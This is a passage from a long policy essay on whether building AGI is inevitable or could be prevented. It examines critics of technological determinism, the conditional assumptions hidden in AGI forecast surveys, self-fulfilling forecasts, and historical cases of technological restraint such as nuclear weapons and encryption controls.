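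Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark argue that AGI is "an unavoidable milestone". In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is close, or that anyone can predict its date precisely. That doesn't quite refute their reading, because an event can be unavoidable even if nobody knows when it will happen. Stronger evidence against it is that his completion conjecture applies only if development continues. Fisher and Severini, who are sceptical of such forecasts, classify Bostrom as someone who thinks superintelligence is likely but not guaranteed.

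Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* goes further and lists the idea that superintelligence is inevitable by 2100 as a common myth about AI. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the call to prohibit superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev have recast Bostrom's forecast as a claim that the technology can't be stopped, and they attribute to Tegmark a view he has explicitly rejected.

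### A test that nobody passes

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three camps, including the one closest to their own concerns. They admit that Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory, but they call him a determinist because he thinks free markets and new technology are the only route to prosperity. That belief is an economic argument for taking that route, and he is so angry with regulators because he thinks they could block it.

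DAIR is the most revealing case. The paper describes DAIR as imagining AI as something people can reshape or even reject, but it also attributes a "societal determinism" to DAIR, because DAIR expects AI to reproduce existing inequalities unless communities organise against it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev set out to investigate how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", which assumes that all three do. They then classify each group as determinist because it holds a belief of the form "unless people do this, that will happen". Anyone who recommends anything has a belief like that, so if DAIR fails this test, it is hard to see who could pass. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves recommend adaptive regulation that learns from the observed effects of AI, and they write that effective governance "requires explicitly rejecting deterministic narratives". Presumably governance will be ineffective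 unless policymakers reject those narratives, so the two are determinists by their own standard.

They also find deterministic thinking in the AI policies of the European Union, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. They criticize Britain's AI Security Institute least, because it studies present harms as well as future ones and seems to learn from experience. But they say that it still treats increasingly powerful models as inevitable.

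A more useful test would compare what a text predicts if nobody intervenes with what it predicts if people try to change course.

| | If nobody intervenes | If people try to change course |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Probably extinction | Survival, if a worldwide halt lasts long enough |
| Andreessen | Growth and abundance | Stagnation, if the regulators win |
| DAIR | AI that entrenches inequality | Technology that communities shape or refuse |
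| Mechanize's founders | Full automation | Full automation, perhaps later |

Only Mechanize's founders expect much the same outcome in both columns, so only they claim that AGI is unstoppable. The test can therefore tell determinist views from others, and it separates MIRI from Mechanize on the question that most divides them, whether AGI could be stopped.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper also contains a better complaint, that each camp offers a choice between two futures and insists on one way of reaching the good one. This is true of MIRI to a considerable extent, and it may lead people to neglect less drastic measures. But MIRI does still offer a choice, and whether it is too narrow depends on whether AI will give people smaller warnings before a catastrophe. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators learned from accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.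 They acknowledge MIRI's answer, that there may be no second chance after losing control of a superintelligence, and leave the question open. If MIRI is right, a policy of learning from accidents will work only until the first such loss of control.

### How a warning sounds to everyone else

The critics' best reply to this close reading is that few people read MIRI's essays. Most people hear that serious people expect superintelligence soon, but they don't hear the "unless". On this view, we should judge a forecast by its effect on the public, whatever its author meant.

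Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who has attended many conferences on AGI, makes this case fairly in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. Salvaggio describes the people there as well-meaning professionals, but argues that people who thought AGI was inevitable developed much of the vocabulary of AI policy, and that doubters have to adopt it to get a hearing. Some even apologise for sounding sceptical. Salvaggio also thinks that warnings about scheming machines help AI companies by making an unreliable product sound powerful.

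All this is plausible, but it is a claim about audiences, and the critics offer little evidence about them. Barkett says that a close reading of two essays can't show whether they persuaded anybody. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave the question of how such ideas reach policymakers to later research. The AI Now Institute claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone, and cites as evidence an interview with Geoffrey Hinton about his fear of the technology he helped build. Hinton did speed up AI, but through decades of research before he began warning people about it. OpenAI, founded partly out of fear of Google, would have been a better example.

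The examples that exist point in both directions. In May 2023, Hinton and many other researchers signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini describe how, less than two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres presented the warning as the view of scientists and experts in general, although they were deeply divided. So the critics are right that the disagreement got lost. But Guterres concluded that the world should act, and proposed steps towards governing AI internationally. Sanders and Casar heard similar warnings and wrote a ban. Trump's talk of winning superintelligence shows that expecting it can also encourage a race.

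If the public effects of a claim matter more than the intentions behind it, critics also have to consider the effects of their own claims. Somebody who reads in an academic paper that the leading campaigners for a ban are fatalists might reasonably conclude that even the campaigners think a ban is hopeless. That would discourage the public debate that the critics want.

### "Normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics of the forecast itself. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents its title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI. Such openness is unusual and helpful, and it raises the question of whether the paper argues for all three.

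"AI as Normal Technology" makes the fullest argument for the prediction that AI will change society slowly. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt the products, which happen at different speeds. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, adoption lags decades behind what is technically possible. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

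Their case for the description overlaps with this. A high exam score shows that a method has improved, but not that anybody has built something useful with it. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan pointed to a "big gap between models and products". But a description of current AI needs regular updating, and the essay dates from April 2025. In June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still described AI in their newsletter as transformative but normal, not as superintelligence. Huang and Brockman may have been wrong to announce AGI in September, but the description now needs a new defence.

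Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, rather than keep powerful AI in a few hands. Slow adoption alone doesn't justify this policy. On MIRI's account, the danger begins when a superintelligence exists in a laboratory, even if hospitals would take another twenty years to adopt one. So Narayanan and Kapoor also need to show that people can keep advanced AI under control. They call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". Almost everybody accepts the value judgement that people should remain in control, but MIRI disputes the prediction that they can.

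Putting all three claims under one slogan also makes them easy to confuse, much as people confuse the three meanings of "AGI is coming". A reviewer for Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, admires the slogan and expects people to misinterpret it in constructive ways. A puzzled post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, shows how the slogan can confuse readers. It takes Narayanan's comments to mean that AI will gradually develop into something very like AGI over the next few decades, and considers "normal" the wrong word for that. If this reading is right, Narayanan disagrees with the companies more about how fast AI will develop than about what it will become.

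### Rival histories of technology

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think the dispute over AGI is really about history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists say the change is inevitable, while weak ones, like Bostrom, say only that it is probable. Weak skeptics also make long-term predictions, but less dramatic ones. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited an analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years.

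The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the clearest case of a strong transformationalist. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. But he argues that each technology helps people build the next, so together the curves produce exponential growth. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the merger of human and machine intelligence our "destiny". His long-standing opponent, Theodore Modis, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one big S-curve for an exponential.

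Both kinds of curve have produced wrong predictions. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from growth in coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising, though Modis had warned that the estimate was only notional.

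Fisher and Severini reduce the argument about growth to a race between bottlenecks and innovations. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster and is steady if the two keep pace. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next easier and growth explodes. The sceptics' best evidence is a 2020 study suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years because new ideas are getting harder to find. This is a serious point about the whole economy, but it is less decisive for AGI, since a single field can still advance quickly if people add money and researchers faster than ideas get harder to find.

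The same gap weakens their main conclusion. They say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must show that machine intelligence is possible, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Only the first is clearly necessary. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 only has to assume about three more years of progress in one field, and doesn't need a view on coal, the Big Bang or the twenty-second century. Fisher and Severini show how much Kurzweil has to prove, but most current forecasters claim much less.

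### Doubtful, but still hard to stop

Fisher and Severini end by arguing that appreciating how uncertain the forecast is gives governments room to assert "some degree of agency" over AI. Companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable feel pressure to get there first, so their belief could help to make it true. The argument makes sense as a point about motives, because a government that doubts AGI is coming has less reason to race towards it. But the people who are racing have to share that doubt, and a sceptical public is little help if the companies' investors remain convinced.

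Doubting the forecast also doesn't refute the unstoppability claim. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 if nobody resists it, and a 9% chance if governments make a serious effort to prevent it. This sceptic rejects the companies' forecasts but thinks governments could do almost nothing to prevent AGI. The earlier forecaster, who gave AGI an 85% chance but thought such an effort would cut that by 50 points, is far more confident than the sceptic both that AGI is coming and that people can prevent it.

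Some reasons for doubting the forecast also make prevention look harder. The AI Now Institute cites an early 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If they were right, AGI would need a new idea, and nobody knows how many chips that idea would require. It might need only a small data centre, which a government would find much harder to detect than an enormous one. So a sceptic who expects AGI to depend on an unknown breakthrough may be unable to rely on the most promising way of controlling it, which is to track chips and large data centres.

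Narayanan and Kapoor combine the two doubts. They reject technological determinism and don't expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. Yet they argue that restricting who can build powerful AI would take unprecedented international coordination, because the necessary knowledge has spread widely. Their view on whether states could enforce a halt is therefore close to Amodei's, although they disagree with him about almost all the reasons a halt might seem urgent.

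## What AGI forecasts assume, and whether they affect the outcome

People who say AGI is coming often cite surveys of AI researchers. Some of the best-known surveys asked researchers to base their forecasts on an assumption that may or may not rule out a ban, so it is hard to tell what the answers imply about whether AGI could be stopped.

### "Without major negative disruption"

In October 2023, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question told them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Of the 2,778 participants, 1,714 answered it, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. AI has advanced so much since the survey that the date is mainly of historical interest, but more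 recent forecasts raise the same difficulty.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used an earlier version of the clause in a 2011 survey, when they asked people at a conference to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote that question in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own survey, which used the vaguer wording about disruption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a third survey, from 2016.

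| Survey | Respondents | Assumption | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | No global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | No major negative disruption | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Presumably the same | About 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,714 | No major negative disruption | 2047 |

The dates aren't directly comparable. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply.

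Readers could easily miss the assumption. Müller and Bostrom state it in the body of their paper but not in the abstract, which gives a one in two chance "around 2040-2050". Grace and colleagues never mention it. Our only evidence that the 2016 respondents saw it too is that AI Impacts describes its 2023 questions as nearly identical to the 2016 ones. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers from their averages. Only 4% of respondents answered "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance, but 16.5% did for the year with a 90% chance.

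Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether a worldwide ban on AGI would count as a "major negative disruption" to human scientific activity. The 2011 wording suggests that the question's designers had something like a nuclear war in mind. A ban could leave nearly all of science alone, and its supporters wouldn't call it negative. But a respondent could also think that closing the leading AI laboratories was just the kind of event the designers meant to exclude.

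If the researchers excluded bans, their forecast is an estimate of P(A if not E), the chance of AGI when nobody makes a serious effort to prevent it. If they allowed for bans, it is an estimate of P(A), the overall chance, and two forecasters can agree on that while disagreeing about how well a ban would work. Either way, the 2047 forecast isn't evidence that AGI is unstoppable, because it doesn't estimate the chance of AGI if people made a serious effort to prevent it.

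Other instructions in the survey steered respondents away from considering what people might decide. AI Impacts told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". It also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Respondents were told to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to". This is a sensible way to study technical progress, but it deliberately leaves out the choices that matter most for prevention.

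Small changes in wording can have large effects. When AI Impacts asked another 774 researchers about machines doing every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. An explicit sentence about bans might also have changed the answers considerably.

### The expert panel's forecast

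The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more recent source. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

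The Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. (A footnote gives a different definition, under which AI has to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

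The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A reader who sees "AGI by 2050" could easily take it to mean that experts think AGI is as likely as not by then. But the date depends on AGI arriving this century. Someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (The calculation is only a guide, since the medians may come from different people.)

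The Institute's summary of the question doesn't tell panelists to assume that governments leave AI alone. Taken literally, then, the 80% should already allow for a successful ban, which makes it an estimate of P(A). Because the definition requires a commercially available system, even a law that only stopped companies from selling AGI would keep the forecast from coming true. But the remaining 20% also has to cover the chances that AGI proves impossible, costs too much, or exists without a majority of the panel acknowledging it. The same wave included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which may be more useful to anyone interested in prevention.

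Two results give good reason to think the panel's dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier wave the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI's AI agents solved one.

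*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does, but not to think it is harder to stop, because forecasters can misjudge how fast engineers work and still be right about what governments could do.

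### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has much shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This is narrower than AGI, but a company could use it to develop AGI faster.

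In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. The forecasters changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. That estimate is quite uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

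Lifland and colleagues make their prediction "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August their group, the AI Futures Project, admitted that it had not made clear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were "explicitly assuming the opposite". The group decided that its future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

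The two conditions aren't quite the same. If a war cut off the supply of chips, AI would no longer be developing as fast as it could, but nobody would have slowed it down deliberately. It is also unclear how much deliberate slowing counts as "substantial". Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks probably isn't enough, whereas a two-year halt clearly would be.

The confusion also makes the group's earlier forecasts harder to compare with its current ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of that change presumably reflects new evidence about AI, but a forecaster who stops allowing for regulation will get earlier dates without any new evidence.

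Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg's latest estimate was a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. He appears to have assumed nothing about regulation. Whether he did matters less than usual, because the forecast covers little more than a year. If there is only a 5% chance of a serious worldwide effort to stop AGI in that time, assuming no such effort would change the forecast by at most five percentage points. For the same reason, the estimate is almost no guide to what such an effort could achieve.

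### When a condition disappears

Lifland and colleagues state their assumption in the text but not in the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". 凤凰网 also includes the assumption in its article but not in the headline, which says that a superhuman AI researcher may arrive next year. Neither omission is dishonest, since headlines have to be short, but many people read only the headline and never see the assumption.

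In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its panel saw "a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that the Institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose rapid progress as the best match for what had happened, not how likely they thought rapid progress was.

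For example, suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. This panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't, and so expects an average share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. A second panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake. Both would answer 26%, although only the first thinks there is a real chance of rapid progress.

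Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question by arguing that researchers can check predictions about the panel and reward accurate ones. That is an advantage, because experts may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. But it doesn't justify reporting the answers as the experts' own probabilities. After further criticism from another forum user, titotal, the Institute changed the report, which by early December 2025 said that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

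Bouchard also objected that all three scenarios involved a lot of progress. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, and agreed to say so when reporting the results. The objection looks weaker now that AI has progressed quickly, but Bouchard was still right that questions can influence answers. In an earlier survey by the Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they were shown examples of other risks and answered in the form "1 in X".

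The scenarios also set aside some effects of regulation. Panelists were to consider what AI could do, because regulation and social norms might prevent people from using all of its capabilities. The instructions did not specify what to assume about laws that stopped companies from developing those capabilities. The answer to the 2026 question about AGI is a probability, which avoids the confusion over percentages, but it is still a forecast of the panel's future opinion.

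### Forecasts with and without a treaty

To find out whether experts think AGI is preventable, researchers would have to ask them for two forecasts. For example, they could ask for the chance of AGI by 2040 if the United States, China and the other leading AI powers sign a particular treaty by 2028, and the chance if they don't. The question would need to specify what the treaty bans, who inspects the data centres and what happens to a country that cheats. Otherwise one expert might imagine a strict ban and another a statement of good intentions.

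No survey or forecasting website appears to have published such a pair for AGI. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* asks whether the United States and China will sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. A 2025 version gave a 26% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040, but only two people had answered, compared with 26 people for a nearby question about whether AGI would lead to human extinction. Even a reliable estimate would only cover the chance of a treaty, not its effect on AGI.

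The AI Futures Project comes closest to providing the other half of the comparison. Rodriguez and Cox describe its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. But the group chose the events to describe what it thinks should happen, so 2040 isn't a forecast of what a typical treaty would achieve. The scenario also describes only a delay, since superintelligence still arrives.

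The group's forecasting model may be more useful because it now simulates how companies train their leading models, so forecasters can estimate the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. Running the model with and without such a policy and comparing the forecast dates would show how much difference the policy makes if states obey it, but not whether they would.

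Even a good pair of forecasts would be easy to misread, because governments are more likely to sign a treaty when AGI looks close. The following invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be technically near or far away:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that states sign a treaty | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2040 without a treaty | 90% | 30% |
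| Chance of AGI by 2040 with a treaty | 60% | 10% |

The treaty cuts the chance of AGI by 30 percentage points in one case and 20 in the other. If states signed it in every case, the chance of AGI would be 35%, compared with 60% if they never did. But a careful forecaster would put the chance at about 54% if states sign and 53% if they don't. Most treaties are signed when AGI is near, so a signing is also evidence that AGI is near, which offsets the treaty's effect in the forecasts. A politician who saw only these two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the treaty is useless.

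Forecasters could reduce the problem by describing the circumstances more fully. They could ask what would happen with and without a treaty, given a certain level of AI in 2028. Or they could ask people to imagine a treaty vote so close that one senator's illness decides it. An illness has nothing to do with how near AGI is, so any difference between the forecasts should be due to the treaty. Even then, nobody could check both forecasts, because only one of the two cases will happen.

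### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast of AGI can also affect whether people build it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how a prediction can make itself true in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his example, customers of a sound bank hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The bank then fails, because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everybody at once. For Merton, the belief had to be false at first and become true because people acted on it. An AGI forecast doesn't fit this exactly, since AGI might have been likely anyway, but the forecast could still make it more likely.

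A prediction can also help prevent what it predicts. In an earlier essay (1936), Merton gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become steadily poorer under capitalism. The prediction helped persuade workers to form unions, which slowed or prevented this impoverishment. Similarly, a campaigner who warns that AGI will kill everybody unless governments stop it hopes the warning will persuade them to do so.

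Suppose a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces a probability *f* that AGI will be built, and people's reactions change the true probability to *g*(*f*). The forecast is accurate only if *f* = *g*(*f*). If warnings lead to regulation, for example, *g*(*f*) might be 0.9 − 0.4*f*. Announcing 90% would then lower the true probability to 54%, so the forecast would be too high. The only accurate forecast would be about 64%.

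If forecasts encourage people to build AGI, more than one forecast may be accurate. Suppose that investors and governments join a race if they hear that AGI is more likely than not, and otherwise stay out. Suppose also that the chance of AGI is 80% with a race and 20% without one. A trusted forecaster could then announce either 20% or 80% and be right. A good record of accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the forecasts had no effect on the outcome.

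Sudden reactions can also cause the opposite problem. If governments ban AGI as soon as the forecast passes 50% but otherwise do nothing, there may be no forecast that is accurate once everybody has heard it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public prediction exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the prediction. These examples simplify real audiences, who hear many forecasters and don't fully trust any of them.

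### Investors, recruits, rivals and governments

AGI forecasts most plausibly fulfil themselves through investment. The AI Futures Project bases its dates partly on how much AI companies will spend, and in August one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, expected more spending than he had the previous December. If investors read the forecasts and spend more, they help pay for the computing power the forecasts depend on. This is part of O'Sullivan's argument that people make AGI seem inevitable by acting as though it were.

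But investors have other reasons to fund AI. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years. A company growing that fast would attract a lot of money even if nobody had heard of AGI. Measuring the influence of forecasts would require an estimate of how much investors would have spent without them, and there doesn't seem to be a good one.

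Forecasts also influence careers. Todd's 2025 article arguing that AGI might arrive by 2030 appeared in a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. A reader who believed it might join an AI company, work on making AI safe or campaign for a ban. The net effect depends on how many readers choose each path and how much they achieve, so forecasts that attract people to the field don't necessarily bring AGI closer.

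A forecast can also start a race if rival states believe it, but even a famous forecast doesn't automatically do so. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had a section called "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, in which the Chinese government combined the country's AI projects and made acquiring chips a high priority. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President J. D. Vance. In August 2026 the group wrote that this part did not seem to have happened, though it expected that some people in China had become more concerned about AGI. This is weak evidence, because it is only one case and Chinese officials may not have read the scenario.

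Forecasts can also lead people to seek limits on AI, as Sanders and Casar did. According to 凤凰网, Kokotajlo wrote that the prospect of an intelligence explosion in 2027 filled him with fear, grief and anger. Since the original scenario, he has tried to prevent it from coming true. 80,000 Hours titled an interview with him *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The November version of Kokotajlo's forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if he succeeds and governments slow AI down, it will be untested rather than false. Critics will probably say it was wrong, which would be unfair. A conditional forecast can help prevent the event it describes without being wrong, so people who want to prevent AGI have a good practical reason to keep the condition in the headline.

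### Does talk of inevitability weaken support for limits?

Critics of the AI industry often claim that people stop supporting limits on AI when they hear that AGI is inevitable. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. There doesn't appear to be a published experiment in which researchers told some people that AGI was unstoppable, told others only that it was likely, and then compared their support for a ban.

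The nearest evidence comes from research on other subjects. In 2012, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons published experiments on how people react to new restrictions, such as lower speed limits. Compared with a comparison group, people viewed a restriction more favourably if they heard it would definitely come into force, and less favourably if they heard it probably would but might not. The psychologists suggested that people accept restrictions they can't change but resist those they might still be able to change.

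If people react to AGI in the same way, the forecast that it is likely could strengthen opposition, while the claim that nobody can stop it could weaken opposition. But people may not accept AGI as easily as a speed limit, which is a familiar rule that restricts drivers directly, because AGI is an unfamiliar technology that might take their jobs or kill them.

Surveys alone can't settle the question. In the expert panel's eighth wave, the groups that expected faster progress also tended to be more positive about AI. The median superforecaster expected AI to be able to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. About 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Expecting fast progress may make people like AI, but people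 who like AI may also follow it more closely and notice how fast it is improving. The groups also differ in education, income and much else.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that competitors would carry on. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. Asking a second group the same question without that assumption would have shown how much the fear of competitors reduces support for slowing down.

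## Whether the building of AGI could be prevented

Anyone who calls AGI unstoppable needs to explain why a determined effort to stop it would fail. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a careful explanation by defending a kind of technological determinism driven by competition rather than by technology itself. States and companies adopt different technologies. Those with more powerful ones get richer, win wars or alarm their neighbours into copying them, and eventually the survivors have much the same technology, whatever they would have preferred.

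### Competition and scale

Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, because determinism holds better at large scales than at small ones. Over a few decades, one country can develop in many different ways, depending on its laws, its leaders and luck. The effect of competition becomes visible across many countries and long periods. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, mentions a case that illustrates both. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns suppressed firearms for about 250 years, which was possible because the country was at peace and mostly closed to foreigners. American warships forced Japan to open up in the 1850s, and within a few decades it had a modern army.

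The theory predicts that if AGI gives its owners a large economic or military advantage, and several rivals remain independent of each other, one of them will eventually build it. The theory doesn't predict when. Suppose a coalition is holding AGI back and has a 3% chance of collapsing each year. It then has a 74% chance of lasting ten years, a 40% chance of lasting thirty, and a 5% chance of lasting a century. Both a determinist and a campaigner for a ten-year halt could accept these figures.

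The prediction also depends on how many rivals there are and what they believe. If two powers are far ahead of everyone else, an agreement between them removes most of the pressure to build AGI, at least until others catch up. Competition favors technologies that help their owners, but if MIRI is right, a state that built superintelligence would gain nothing from it, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Governments would still build it if they wrongly expected to benefit, so we can't use the theory to predict what they will do without knowing how dangerous they think it is.

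### Five attempts at restraint

History offers some evidence about how well restraint works. These five cases come up often in arguments about AGI:

| | Who restrained what | For how long | Value of the technology | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Many governments banned the cloning of babies, without a binding worldwide treaty | About 30 years since Dolly the sheep | Small at first, perhaps large over generations | Ordinary reproduction, fertility treatment |
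| Nuclear weapons | The nuclear powers and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limited their spread | More than 50 years, with some failures | Very high for defence | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally |
| Nuclear power | Regulators, voters and governments in some countries blocked or closed reactors | Decades | High | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity, later wind and solar |
| Recombinant DNA (joining DNA from different organisms) | Biologists paused some experiments, then agreed safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975 | Months for the pause, a few years for the strictest rules | Very high, as became clear later | Few |
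| Strong encryption | The US government restricted its export | Most of the 1990s | High for commerce and privacy | Weaker encryption, foreign products |

The founders of Mechanize would look first at the table's last column, since they think restraint lasts only where people can easily do without the technology. Encryption had no good substitute, and Barnett and colleagues point out that American controls on it collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. This explanation fits most of the table and also Dafoe's theory, since a country can forgo cloning babies without becoming more likely to lose a war.

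Nuclear weapons fit less well. They are extremely powerful and have no real substitute, yet Maas reports that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have the weapons today. A determinist can correctly answer that the bomb was still built and that every great power has it. The record is good evidence that an agreement could keep AGI from spreading to dozens of countries, but not that one could prevent it from being built at all. Anyone who thinks that a single AGI could end in catastrophe would consider a ban with nine exceptions a complete failure.

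The encryption case is weaker evidence than it seems that AGI couldn't be stopped, because American officials were trying to contain software that people had already written and could copy for free. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, another of the determinists' examples, failed because people smuggled the designs abroad. A halt to AGI would mean preventing people from working out the design, so these cases are a better guide to what would happen after somebody built AGI. Even the encryption controls caused some delay, since American companies spent years selling foreigners web browsers with deliberately weakened security.

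People who want a pause often cite the Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which shows that scientists can stop promising work when they are worried about it. But the biologists intended to resume their work, and did so within months. Their success shows that a small group of colleagues can delay research briefly, but it isn't evidence that the building of AGI could be prevented.

### What the lists of cases leave out

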